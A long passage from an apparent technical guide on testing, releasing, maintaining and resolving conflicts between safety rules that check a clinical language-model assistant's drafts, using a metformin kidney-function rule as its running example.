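In a replay, the software runs the new rule on drafts the assistant has already written, using the patient facts as they were when each draft was written. If it uses the current record instead, it may check a draft from March against an eGFR from May.

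Suppose a hospital replays 10,000 drafts and the rule fires on 60. A pharmacist can read all 60 and count the false blocks. Any missed contraindications are among the other 9,940, where a random sample of 100 would probably contain none. The hospital can find them more efficiently by using pharmacy records to list patients who received metformin after a draft, selecting those whose eGFR was below 30, and checking whether the rule fired.

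Old drafts may come from an older model that writes differently, so the team should also have the current model write new drafts for a few hundred past patients with diabetes and failing kidneys. These drafts add many relevant cases that a random sample lacks.

### Silent running on live cases

In silent running, also called shadow mode or a silent trial, the rule runs on live cases and the software logs its verdicts, but the doctor sees the draft unchanged. This can reveal problems that don't show up in tests on old data. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random affected infant above a random unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the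 development data. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live cases. A fixed rule cannot lose accuracy in the same way, but the software that supplies its facts can, for example when a clinic starts to send laboratory results as scanned pages.

Silent running can also inform formal safety documents. In an NHS study of AI for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, reviewers examined the hidden outputs afterwards. They used the findings to choose settings and to prepare a safety case under DCB0160, the standard for managing clinical risk when NHS organisations in England deploy health software.

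Silent trials have no accepted length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, reports that methods vary widely and that formal guidance is lacking. It seems sensible to run the trial until the rule has fired enough times to judge it. If the rule fires 60 times per 10,000 drafts, a hospital that produces 400 drafts a day would need 25 days to record 60 firings.

Silent running is a problem for hard rules because the software detects a dangerous recommendation but still lets it through. A pharmacist should read the log every day and call the doctor whenever the rule correctly flagged a recommendation. If the hospital can't spare anyone to do that, it should skip silent running and start with a small release that sends every firing to a clinician.

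### Staged release and withdrawal

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot after silent running, with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. For the metformin rule, the pilot could run in a single diabetes clinic, with a pharmacist reading every draft the rule changes or withholds.

The team should rerun its test cases in the live system before the pilot begins. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found that moving alerts between computing environments repeatedly caused failures. For instance, the test system may use a different code from the live system for the same eGFR result.

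Each stage adds to the evidence from testing. If Utah's physicians had found no harmful renewals among the pilot's first 250 patients, the true rate of harmful renewals could still have been as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 patients with no harmful renewals would have lowered that upper limit to about 0.24%, if the patients were similar and the physicians missed no harmful renewals.

If the team switches off the metformin rule, the software will allow every metformin recommendation. It is usually safer to restore the previous version or, if the rule is new, to send all metformin recommendations to a clinician. Switching a faulty rule off may be better if it withholds a drug that patients urgently need. The team should decide in advance which option to use and rehearse it, including at night. After changing a rule, the team should run a few test cases to confirm that the change has reached every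 server.

The hospital also needs a log of every draft the faulty rule handled. After its drug identifier problem, the Department of Veterans Affairs could not say which of about 250,000 patients had been harmed.

### When a new drug is missing from the list

Suppose a company launches a tablet that combines metformin with a newer diabetes drug, under a brand name that doesn't indicate either ingredient. A patient with an eGFR of 25 already takes it, and the assistant's draft advises her to continue. A model trained before the launch would be unlikely to suggest the tablet unprompted, but it can copy the name from her medication list.

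If the rule relies on a list of product names, the software finds no match, treats the draft as not recommending metformin, and returns "allow" with no error message. The test cases may all still pass, because the team wrote them before the tablet existed.

| How the software looks for metformin | Tablet is in the hospital's drug database | Tablet is not there yet |
|---|---|---|
| Product names listed in the rule | Allow, until someone adds the name | Allow |
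| Ingredients, with no match treated as "not metformin" | Repair | Allow |
| Ingredients, with no match treated as unknown | Repair | Escalate |

Basing rules on ingredients is the better basic design, because one entry in the drug database updates every rule that concerns metformin. There is still a delay after the launch until the hospital loads the new entry. The US National Library of Medicine publishes a full edition of RxNorm each month and smaller updates each week, but a hospital that loads only the monthly edition could be several weeks behind.

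New drugs are approved often enough for this to matter. Wolters Kluwer's *Trusted medication intelligence to support high-stakes clinical decisions* (2026) reports 151 novel drug approvals in the US from 2023 to 2025, or about one a week. That total would not normally include new combinations of two established drugs, so the number of unfamiliar product names is higher.

Treating an unmatched drug as unknown solves this problem. Under the three-valued logic, the metformin rule escalates the draft only if the patient's eGFR is below 30 or unknown. But the allergy and interaction rules can't be settled for an unknown drug either, so most of these drafts will go to a clinician. That is reasonable when the hospital's software has no information about the drug.

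This default works only if the software can identify an unfamiliar word as a drug. In a structured medication field, any entry that fails to match is suspect, but in free text the software may skip over a new brand name. This is another reason to have the model put each drug in its own field. Misspellings and local abbreviations will also fail to match, so the hospital should count these escalations during silent running and add the common variants as aliases before release.

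### Rules for an outbreak

A rule for an outbreak has to be ready in days, and its medical content may change within a week. Published accounts from Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 describe how hospitals handled this, although none of the systems they used included a language model.

In September 2014, Thomas Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia, went to the emergency department of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas. A nurse recorded his travel during influenza screening. An independent panel found that nobody told the physician about it in person, according to Health Data Management's *EHR Challenges at Texas Hospital Led to 2014 Ebola Misdiagnosis*. The hospital sent Duncan home, and he later returned and died of Ebola.

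The hospital first said that a flaw in its record system had kept the travel history from the physician, but withdrew the claim a day later, according to Health Data Management's *Texas Health Resources Does a Turnaround on EHR Flaw*. Its chief clinical officer gave a more useful explanation in Healthcare Innovation's *How the Texas Health Resources Informatics Team Responded to Ebola Crisis*, saying that the hospital had all the information needed for the diagnosis, but at the wrong stages of care. The hospital then moved the travel question earlier in triage, according to Health Data Management's *Epic Defends Integrity of EHR System at Texas Hospital*.

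For an outbreak rule to work, the software must therefore collect the relevant patient fact and act on it before the doctor decides what to do. In a patient's later account on The Health Care Blog, the nurse asked whether the patient had been to an Ebola-infected country only after the team had settled on a plan, while filling in the remaining fields on the computer.

Several organisations built tools quickly once they had a reason to:

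- Massachusetts General Hospital had software that matched travel history with symptoms five days after doctors confirmed the first US Ebola case, according to Fox News' *Hospital records are adapting to flag Ebola*.
- Georgia's health department took six days to turn an existing disease-reporting system into one for monitoring returning travellers, as Parham, Edison and colleagues (2015), in *Ebola Active Monitoring System for Travelers Returning from West Africa*, describe.
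- Partners HealthCare in Boston designed, tested and released a COVID-19 symptom check for its staff within a week, according to *A Web-Based, Mobile-Responsive Application to Screen Health Care Workers for COVID-19 Symptoms*.
- Taiwan linked immigration records to patients' medical records within a few days, and later widened the search to more travel and occupations, as *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* reports.

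These times don't show how many infected people the tools missed. Only the Boston hospital's Ebola software and Taiwan's system showed the information to clinicians treating patients. Georgia and Taiwan started from systems already in wide use, which probably explains much of their speed.

*Rapid response to COVID-19* (Reeves, Hollandsworth and colleagues, 2020) describes tools that the University of California, San Diego's health system built within about six weeks of opening its command centre on 5 February. Front-desk staff had to complete travel and symptom questions for every patient, and a positive answer triggered an alert that offered the clinician the right testing and isolation orders. The team built the tools so that they could be edited quickly, because screening requirements and laboratory procedures changed often after the first release.

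The hospital already tested for older coronaviruses, and a patient or doctor could have mistaken a positive result for COVID-19, so Reeves and colleagues relabelled those tests "NON-COVID-19 coronavirus". A software rule that searched for a positive "coronavirus" result would have caused a similar error by isolating patients with ordinary colds.

Apparently no one has published an account of a measles, mpox or influenza rule used to constrain a language model in 2025 or 2026, so analogy is the best guide. Suppose measles breaks out near a hospital where a language model drafts plans for emergency department patients. The model has no information about an outbreak that began after its training unless someone supplies it. A new rule might require the plan to begin with isolation for any patient who has a fever and a rash and has been in an affected area in the past 21 days.

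Few records show where a patient has been, so the rule would return "unknown" for most patients with a rash and overwhelm the reviewers. The hospital needs to add a question about this at check-in on the same day, as San Diego did. It should also keep the list of affected areas separate from the rest of the rule, so that staff can add a county after a quick check by a second person, without retesting the logic.

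An emergency justifies shortening the ordinary procedure, but some steps can be shortened more than others. An infectious-disease doctor and a second checker can approve the rule within hours, and the positive and negative test cases take little longer. Replaying last month's records overnight gives a rough estimate of how much work the rule will create. Silent running takes the most time and leaves patients unprotected, so the hospital can instead start by sending every case in which the rule fires to a clinician. The hospital should still have a tested way to withdraw the rule, because a rule written in a day is more likely to need withdrawing.

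An outbreak can also disrupt older rules. When the pandemic moved many appointments to video, *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* (Feldman, Szerencsy and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework for reviewing decision support that hospitals had designed for in-person visits. For example, a reminder that runs when a nurse records a patient's weight may never run during a video call.

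### Safety warnings and recalls

A safety warning about a drug may call for a new rule, a change to an old one or no rule. In May 2020 the FDA asked several companies to recall extended-release metformin because some batches contained too much NDMA, a probable carcinogen. It advised patients to keep taking their tablets until a doctor or pharmacist could replace them, since stopping diabetes treatment can be dangerous. An emergency rule against recommending metformin would have done more harm than the contamination.

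The recall applied to particular batches, and a patient's medical record seldom includes the batch number, so pharmacies had to trace the tablets. The most useful rule would have had the assistant add a note to plans for patients on extended-release metformin, asking the doctor to have the pharmacy check the batch.

Warnings can also make a rule less strict. Until 2016, the US label based metformin's kidney limit on creatinine alone. The FDA then replaced it with the current eGFR thresholds, which allowed more patients with mildly reduced kidney function to take the drug. A hospital that kept the old rule would have continued to block appropriate treatment.

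In a US recall, the company notifies its direct customers, such as wholesalers and pharmacies, and they pass the notice on. The FDA also publishes recalls and emails safety alerts to subscribers. The person who owns a rule in a hospital's software may still not hear about a recall, so they should subscribe to the alerts and have a named contact in the pharmacy.

Waiting for a commercial drug database to add an urgent warning is risky because the vendor has to edit and test the entry before the hospital can load it. Wolters Kluwer, which sells such content, recommends that outputs pass threshold-based testing before use, but gives no figure for how long a safety warning takes to reach users. A hospital can measure the delay itself, from the FDA's notice to the first correct verdict in its live system, and write a temporary rule whenever the delay is too long.

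A temporary rule needs an early review date, perhaps two weeks away, and a condition for ending it, such as the arrival of the corrected database entry. If nobody reviews a temporary ban on time, it should send cases to a clinician instead of lapsing. A travel question can end once the health department declares the outbreak over, because staff would learn to click past it if it stayed for another year.

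### When a rule change needs regulatory review

Some clinical assistants count as medical devices in the United States. The law exempts certain decision support software, mainly tools that let clinicians independently check the basis of each recommendation. A device's manufacturer generally must make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get FDA authorization for specified changes in advance.

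In its current guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA asks for a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For the metformin rule, a plan might describe how the manufacturer will adapt the software to laboratory systems that report eGFR in a new format, and set the number of test cases and the pass mark for each update.

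The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance gives more detail on where the limits lie. It recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. It also recommends that the plan state whether a change will apply everywhere or differ between sites, which matters for a product that lets each hospital add its own rules. On these principles, the FDA might treat some changes to the metformin rule as follows:

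| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Add a missing metformin tablet, so that the rule covers every product as the FDA authorised | No new submission; the manufacturer documents the fix |
| Read eGFR results from a new laboratory system | Suitable for a plan |
| Lower the threshold from 30 to 25 | New submission, unless an authorised plan specifies the change |
| Extend an adult product to children | New submission |

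A manufacturer that releases an update after it misses its pass mark has deviated from the plan. According to the 2024 edition, a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction. Changing the plan usually requires FDA review.

The guidance covers software that contains an AI model. A rule executor sold separately as ordinary software might instead be covered by FDA's draft guidance for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

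These plans help least in an unforeseen emergency. The FDA would be unlikely to grant blanket permission to add urgent rules, because such a request would be too vague to test. A manufacturer could ask in advance for narrower permission, such as to update the list of affected areas in an existing travel rule. If an outbreak or warning requires a rule that no plan covers, the hospital can stop using the assistant for the affected patients while the manufacturer asks the FDA what to submit.

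## Finding and settling conflicts between rules

A rule can pass all its own tests and still fail when it runs alongside others. Suppose the diabetes clinic adds a local policy to recommend metformin to every patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The policy suits most of these patients, but if one has an eGFR of 25, it requires metformin while the kidney rule forbids it. If the software checks the finished draft against both rules, no draft can pass, so the model uses up its two repairs and the software escalates the case.

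### Four faults to look for

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The local policy requires metformin at an eGFR of 25, and the kidney rule forbids it | No draft satisfies both rules |
| Hidden rule | A soft rule for any eGFR below 45 runs first, and the software stops at the first match | The ban below 30 never decides a case |
| Duplication | The ban appears in both the diabetes rules and the kidney rules | Someone updates one copy, and the old one keeps firing |
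| Gap | One rule covers an eGFR below 30 and another covers 31 to 45 | Neither fires at exactly 30 |

Staff will probably notice the contradiction because drafts keep failing. The other faults can last much longer because the software still returns a verdict each time. The hidden rule is the most dangerous of these. If a patient has an eGFR of 25, the drug is contraindicated, but the doctor would see only the soft rule, which she is allowed to override.

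### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Anyone who reads the two metformin rules together can see the contradiction. But 100 rules make 4,950 pairs, and few people would read them all carefully. A solver can check the pairs instead. It takes a set of logical statements, which may include comparisons between numbers, and either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist.

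Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, use a solver called Z3 to compare rules from clinical guidelines. They write each rule as a condition and an action. Let D stand for "the patient has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes" and e for her eGFR:

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Local policy | D | Recommend metformin |
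| Kidney rule | e < 30 | Forbid metformin |

The check then has four steps.

1. Ordinary code compares the actions. Both concern metformin, and one recommends what the other forbids, so they disagree. If the rules concerned different drugs, the check would end here.
2. The solver looks for a patient who meets both conditions. In the language that Z3 reads, the question is:

```
(declare-const new_diabetes Bool)
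(declare-const egfr Real)
(assert (>= egfr 0.0))
(assert new_diabetes)      ; the local policy applies
(assert (< egfr 30.0))     ; the kidney rule applies
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns "sat", meaning such a patient can exist, and gives an example, such as new_diabetes = true and egfr = 25. It could equally return another eGFR from 0 up to 30, such as 0 or 29.

3. The solver checks whether either condition contains the other. A new patient with an eGFR of 80 meets only the policy's condition, and a patient who has had diabetes for years and has an eGFR of 25 meets only the kidney rule's. The conditions merely overlap, which Xie and Du call a local conflict.
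4. The clinicians look at the example patient and change a rule. Here they might limit the policy to an eGFR of 45 or above, in line with the label. The solver then looks for a patient with D, e ≥ 45 and e < 30, and answers "unsat".

The last answer is a proof that covers every possible eGFR, which no number of test cases could provide. The example in step 2 is just as useful, because a doctor who can't read logic can still say what should happen to a new patient with an eGFR of 25.

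Similar questions find the other faults:

- **Hidden rule:** can a patient have an eGFR below 30 but not below 45? The answer is "unsat", so if the broader rule runs first, the narrower one never decides.
- **Duplication:** if two rules have the same action, can a patient meet one condition but not the other? If not, one of the rules is redundant.
- **Gap:** can a patient have an eGFR that no rule covers? The solver returns 30.

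A solver works only with the statements it receives. The code above gives every patient an eGFR, so it misses a second conflict between the original rules. When the eGFR is missing, the policy recommends metformin while the kidney rule escalates the case. To find this conflict, the developer has to add a statement that the eGFR may be missing. Similarly, if one rule names metformin and another names biguanides, the drug class that includes metformin, the solver will treat the two as unrelated unless someone adds a statement linking them.

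Checking rules in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. Suppose a hospital requires every plan for new diabetes to include metformin or an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of diabetes tablet that also protects the heart and kidneys. The kidney rule forbids metformin below an eGFR of 30, and another rule forbids SGLT2 inhibitors in patients whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Any two of these rules can be followed together, but no plan satisfies all three for a patient with both problems. A developer can find this conflict by giving a solver all three rules at once and asking whether any patient would have no permitted plan.

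### Conflicts between real guidelines

Many of these conflicts come from the guidelines that hospitals adopt, because most guidelines cover one disease and many patients have several. *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines* describes a 2005 example in which Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied all the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. She would have had to take 12 medicines in 19 doses.

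Kidney disease is a particularly common source of conflicts. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, examined 12 guidelines from NICE, which writes national guidelines for England. They found 32 potentially serious conflicts between the drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes and 11 other common conditions. Chronic kidney disease accounted for 27 of them. In 13 of these the doctor should avoid the drug, and in the other 14 change the dose. The diabetes guideline discussed only one of the 32, which concerned heart failure. It also mentioned only two of the 133 potentially serious interactions between its drugs and others that the guidelines recommended.

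NICE published those guidelines between 2006 and 2011, so the counts are out of date, but they still show that rules can conflict even when a team encodes each guideline faithfully. Real patients are affected too. *Drug interactions detected by a computer-assisted prescription system in primary care patients* reports on 593 people in Spain, aged 65 to 74, who had several diseases and took many medicines. Half had at least one relevant interaction between drugs, and 23.9% had one between a drug and a disease.

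Xie and Du looked for conflicts within 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors:

| Relation between two rules | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions overlap, actions conflict | 2,442 | Recommend the drug at an eGFR of 30–45 with diabetes; forbid it when low blood pressure causes symptoms |
| One condition contains the other, actions differ | 115 | Forbid metformin below an eGFR of 30; avoid it below 45 |
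| Same condition, actions conflict | 37 | Continue the drug below an eGFR of 15; stop it below 15 |
| One condition contains the other, same action | 57 | Two recommendations for overlapping groups of diabetes patients |
| Same condition, same action | 16 | Avoid the drug in severe liver disease, stated twice |

By these counts, about 94% of the conflicts arise only when a patient meets two separate conditions, although the abstract gives 90.6%. Fewer than 100 rules could produce a total as large as 2,442, since 50 rules that recommend a drug and 49 that forbid it could form 2,450 pairs. Many of these pairs are ordinary indications and contraindications. A doctor would know that the contraindication normally takes priority, but someone has to write that down for software. The two metformin rules barely contradict each other either, since "avoid" and "forbid" differ only in strength and roughly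 follow the drug's label. The 37 direct contradictions matter more, because ranking one disease above another can't settle whether to continue or stop the same drug in the same patient.

### Translating guidelines for the solver

Guidelines are written in prose, so they must be translated into logic before the solver can use them. Developers were using solvers to combine treatment pathways for patients with several diseases before language models could help with this translation, as *A Flexible Approach for Finding Optimal Paths with Minimal Conflicts* (2017) describes. A model can now write the first draft. Al-Dajani and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model turn cancer guidelines into logical formulas so that experts could review the contradictions and gaps. The researchers report that the experts had less to correct with each newer model they tried.

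The translation remains the weak point. Xie and Du used DeepSeek-V3.1 for it, and one of them, who has training in medicine and data science, checked 565 of the rules. Of these, 80.1% exactly matched the guideline. In 63 of the 111 errors, the model had dropped a condition that the guideline stated elsewhere. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" could become a rule that also applied to patients without diabetes. Such a rule can create conflicts that the guidelines don't contain. Xie and Du corrected the errors before they counted the conflicts above.

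Even with uncorrected translations, the solver did much better than models that read the rules directly. It found 89.8% of the conflicts in a benchmark of 226 rule pairs, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5. Adding unrelated rules to the prompt made the models do worse. The size of the gap is unreliable, because Xie and Du built the benchmark from their own system's output. Clinical experts corrected the labels, but the test was unlikely to include conflicts the system had never proposed. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. About one in six of the conflicts the solver flagged was not a real conflict, so someone still has to review each one.

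Newer tools, none of them specific to medicine, divide this work differently:

- *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a formal specification of a policy, then code with a proof that it matches the specification. People must still check that the specification matches the original text and that its rules don't conflict.
- *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) lets a solver call on a language model for conditions that remain in plain English. This might suit a passage such as "assess the benefit and risk of continuing", but the solver's answer then depends on the model's judgement.
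- *VERAFI* (2025), a system for finance, uses a model to translate written policies into logic and then puts the result in the prompt. It cites a feature of Amazon's Bedrock service as a deployed example of the same kind of translation.

*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) compares writing a policy in logic with two common alternatives, putting it in the prompt and turning it into a program. Logic is clearly better than an ordinary program for finding conflicts, because a solver can search all possible patients for one for whom the rules conflict, while a program gives a result only for the patient it receives.

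### Deciding which rule wins

A solver can find a patient for whom rules conflict, but it can't determine how to treat her. Developers mostly settle such conflicts in one of four ways, each of which can harm someone.

With a fixed priority, every rule has a rank, and the highest-ranking rule applies when rules conflict. This is predictable and easy to audit, but it can fail for patients whose cases weren't considered when the ranks were set. If local policies outrank national rules, the clinic's policy applies and the new patient with an eGFR of 25 gets metformin.

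Giving priority to the more specific rule works well for deliberate exceptions, such as allowing cetuximab with adagrasib for a KRAS G12C mutation. But it would also let an old protocol that recommends half-dose metformin for an eGFR between 15 and 29 override the kidney rule, because the protocol is narrower. The method cannot settle conflicts between rules whose conditions overlap without either being narrower, as in the metformin example and most of the conflicts that Xie and Du found.

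When rules conflict over a draft, the more restrictive action is the natural choice, and the four verdicts already work this way. It protects the new patient, who can take another drug. It is less safe when withholding treatment is also dangerous. Suppose a patient who has fallen also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. One rule recommends an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation, and another advises against anticoagulants after a fall. The restrictive choice leaves her without protection against a stroke, which many doctors would judge the greater risk.

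Referring the conflict to a doctor suits cases like this one, provided one is available in time. Frequent referrals delay treatment and lead reviewers to dismiss prompts without reading them carefully. They also mean that two patients with the same facts may get different answers depending on who is on duty.

The hospital can avoid much of this trouble by referring conflicts to the rules' owners before release instead of to a doctor for each patient. The owners can settle the metformin conflict once by adding "eGFR of 45 or above" to the policy. For unforeseen conflicts, a reasonable default is to let a hard prohibition override any recommendation, whatever its source, and send all other conflicts to a clinician.

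### Color Health's stacked rules

Color Health's cancer tool ranks whole sets of rules in a fixed order. In Al-Dajani and colleagues' example, the national cancer network's guidelines form the base, those of the American Society of Clinical Oncology rank above them, and the hospital's own rules are at the top. The tool combines the recommendations from all the layers. When they conflict, it either applies the rule from the highest layer or shows the conflict to the clinician.

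Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a higher-priority rule may unintentionally cancel part of a lower-priority one. Suppose a national rule recommends metformin for new diabetes unless the eGFR is below 30, and a hospital adds "recommend metformin at the first visit". The hospital only wanted to change the timing, but if its rule replaces the national one, the kidney exception is lost.

They suggest keeping each set of rules narrow, for example by separating breast cancer from other cancers, and may add automatic detection in later versions. Narrow sets limit how far a mistake can spread, but would not have prevented this one, because both rules concern new diabetes. A safer design would require the hospital to state which part of the lower rule it is changing, and keep hard rules out of the stack so that no layer can cancel them. The UCSF study did not measure how often one layer cancels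 part of another.

### EndoGov's numbered priorities

*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ranks individual rules instead. The system sorts cancers of the womb lining into four risk groups, which help determine treatment after surgery. European guidelines let some molecular findings outweigh the tumour's appearance. For example, certain mutations in POLE, a gene involved in copying DNA, usually mean an excellent outlook even if the tumour looks aggressive under the microscope.

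The researchers compiled the guidelines into 12 rules. These five show how the priorities work:

| Priority | Condition | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 protein | High |
| 2 | Abnormal p53, stage IA, no growth into the muscle of the womb | High-intermediate |
| 3 | Mismatch repair deficiency, stage II or above | High-intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or above | High |

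When several rules match, the one with the lowest priority number applies, and a tie goes to the higher risk group. Explicit links also record that one rule overrides another or is an exception to it. The two p53 rules need such a link because they share priority 2. With the tie-break alone, the result would always be the high-risk group, and the exception would never apply.

EndoGov chose the correct group for 94.3% of 541 patients from a public cancer database. Fixed high-priority rules decided 279 cases, and the rest went to lower-priority rules and, where the answer was unclear, a language model. Among the 224 patients for whom a high-priority rule should have been decisive, EndoGov violated the rule for two (0.9%), compared with 17.3% for GPT-4o alone. Both times, it had wrongly applied the p53 exception. The same two errors appeared whichever language model the researchers used, as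 one would expect if the fault lay in the rules.

Accuracy did depend on the model. It was 88.2% with Llama 3.3, but with Qwen2.5 it was 79.1%, slightly below the 80.0% that the rules achieved without a model. On 95 patients from a second database, EndoGov scored 84.2%. All 15 errors occurred in patients whose tumour type the system had identified wrongly, and in 14 of them it placed a high-risk patient in a lower group. As in the MedDEx benchmark built from decision trees, the correct answers came from the same guidelines as the rules, so the score measures only how faithfully the system follows those guidelines.

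The published priorities also contain conflicts. A stage III tumour with mismatch repair deficiency matches the last two rules in the table, and the priority 3 rule classifies it as high-intermediate risk. *Impact of Coexisting Adenomyosis on the Histopathological, Immunohistochemical, and Molecular Features* summarises the 2021 European guidelines, which classify it as high risk, or place it in a still more serious group if some tumour remains after surgery. Swapping the two priorities would correct this. The priority 3 rule decided none of the 279 cases, so the software may not follow the table exactly.

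The POLE rule is more worrying because it assigns low risk at any stage and outranks every other rule. Santoro, Angelico and colleagues (2021), in *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer*, explain that the guidelines assign low risk only up to stage II, because more advanced POLE tumours are rare and their behaviour is unclear. According to *Beyond Molecular Classification*, the 2025 guidelines still give no firm advice on treating these advanced tumours and suggest that specialists discuss each case. A rule layer should therefore escalate a stage III POLE tumour, because a low-risk label could lead a doctor to omit treatment that the patient needs.

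Only two researchers checked the rules. The first author translated the guideline tables, and a second researcher compared each rule with its source. When they disagreed, they returned to the text. Three gynaecological oncologists gave the override mechanism top marks for trust, but they reviewed 20 of the system's outputs, not the rules. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a formal validation, and they plan to have three oncologists rate every rule against the guidelines. Those oncologists should also see example patients who match two rules at once, because checking rules one at a time can't show that their order is wrong.

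## Keeping rules working when the model or the records change

A rule depends on the model's wording, the hospital's codes and current medical advice. Other people change these, often without knowing that a rule relies on them. The metformin rule could fail in several ways without anyone editing it.

| Change | What goes wrong | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model writes "her usual tablets" where the old one named metformin | Fewer firings |
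| Changed instructions | Someone asks for shorter answers, and the model drops the medication field | More repairs and escalations |
| Fine-tuning | The model stops producing output that the software can read | Far more withheld drafts |
| Renamed laboratory code | The software no longer finds new eGFR results | A slow fall in firings and a slow rise in escalations |
| Revised guideline | The rule enforces outdated advice | Nothing unusual in the logs, but complaints from doctors |

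A changed laboratory code is the most misleading of these. Suppose a patient has an eGFR of 52 in January, the laboratory changes the code for eGFR in March, and her next result, in April, is 25. The software finds only the January result, which is within the rule's 12-month limit, and allows metformin. It won't escalate her drafts until that result expires the following January.

Rules that search for particular words are especially likely to fail when the model changes. In the Duke University rule layer that Wu and colleagues built, one rule looks for any of 14 phrases to check that a recommendation to escalate tells the patient to seek care. A model that gave the same advice in other words would break this rule every time. Wu and colleagues calibrated their checks on output from GPT-5.2 and acknowledge that weaker models might need their own tuning.

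### Silent failures in older systems

A rule fails silently when it no longer fires in cases where it should and no error message appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe two silent failures and two floods of false alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used each alert's record in normal periods to estimate how often it should have fired.

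| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 | Over 3 years | 9,774 missing alerts | The alert failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers graphed the firings of all 201 active alerts |
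| Reminders across the system | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | A drug classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost immediately |

An alert can fire several times for one patient, so fewer patients were affected than these totals suggest.

Users quickly noticed the extra alerts, which included a suggestion to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, but did not notice the missing ones for years. The amiodarone failure was especially hard to notice because patients already taking the drug kept the old code, and the alert only applied after a year of treatment. The number of alerts therefore didn't change in the first year, and over the whole period the alert still fired about 70% as often as expected.

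The lead alert stopped because the two added conditions, on sex and smoking status, had no values, so they were always false. The hospital's change log had no entry for the edit, and a fault in the automatic audit log meant that no one could reconstruct the sequence of changes. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 said malfunctions occurred at least once a year. The sample was small and self-selected, so the exact proportions mean little. More usefully, the survey found that 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and only 6 from reviewing performance reports.

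A rule layer around a language model can't rely on users in this way. A doctor who is used to seeing an alert might notice its absence, but the rule layer repairs the draft before she reads it, so she can't tell if the metformin rule has stopped working.

The Boston hospital had built its own record system, but commercial systems have similar faults. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which analysts or users had noticed. In one, staff forgot for two winters to switch a flu vaccination reminder back on. Another involved an alert for a clinic department that the record system no longer used. The researchers could not explain nine other anomalies, so the true number may be higher. They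 estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will have one or two malfunctions a year.

In 2018 Wright and colleagues classified 68 malfunctions from 14 sites and found that new codes and terms were among the most frequent causes. One case closely resembles the new metformin tablet missing from a rule's list. When Equetro, a brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, came onto the market, a medical centre added it to the drug dictionary but not to the alert for checking carbamazepine levels. As a result, doctors received the alert only for patients on other brands.

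### The Duke fine-tuning experiment

A change to the model can cause a much more visible fault, though it is easy to misread. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on 1,920 example clinical replies. Each example included a safety card, the structured summary that their rule layer reads. They then tested the model on three benchmarks and counted the replies that broke at least one rule.

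| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With 400 formatting examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinHarm-test (240 cases) | 23.8% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| PatientSafetyBench (400 cases) | 42.8% | 56.3% | 1.5% |
| MedAgentBench (300 cases) | 12.7% | 51.0% | 4.7% |

These are the rates without the rule layer. Fine-tuning raised them by 13 to 38 percentage points, mainly because the model stopped producing valid safety cards, even though it had just trained on examples of them. Adding 400 examples that enforced the format fixed this and brought all three rates below their starting points.

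With the rule layer on, violations reached the user in at most 1.7% of cases at every stage. The maximum, 5 of 300 cases on MedAgentBench, came after the formatting fix, not when the model was at its worst. The rate before any fine-tuning was 0.7%, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

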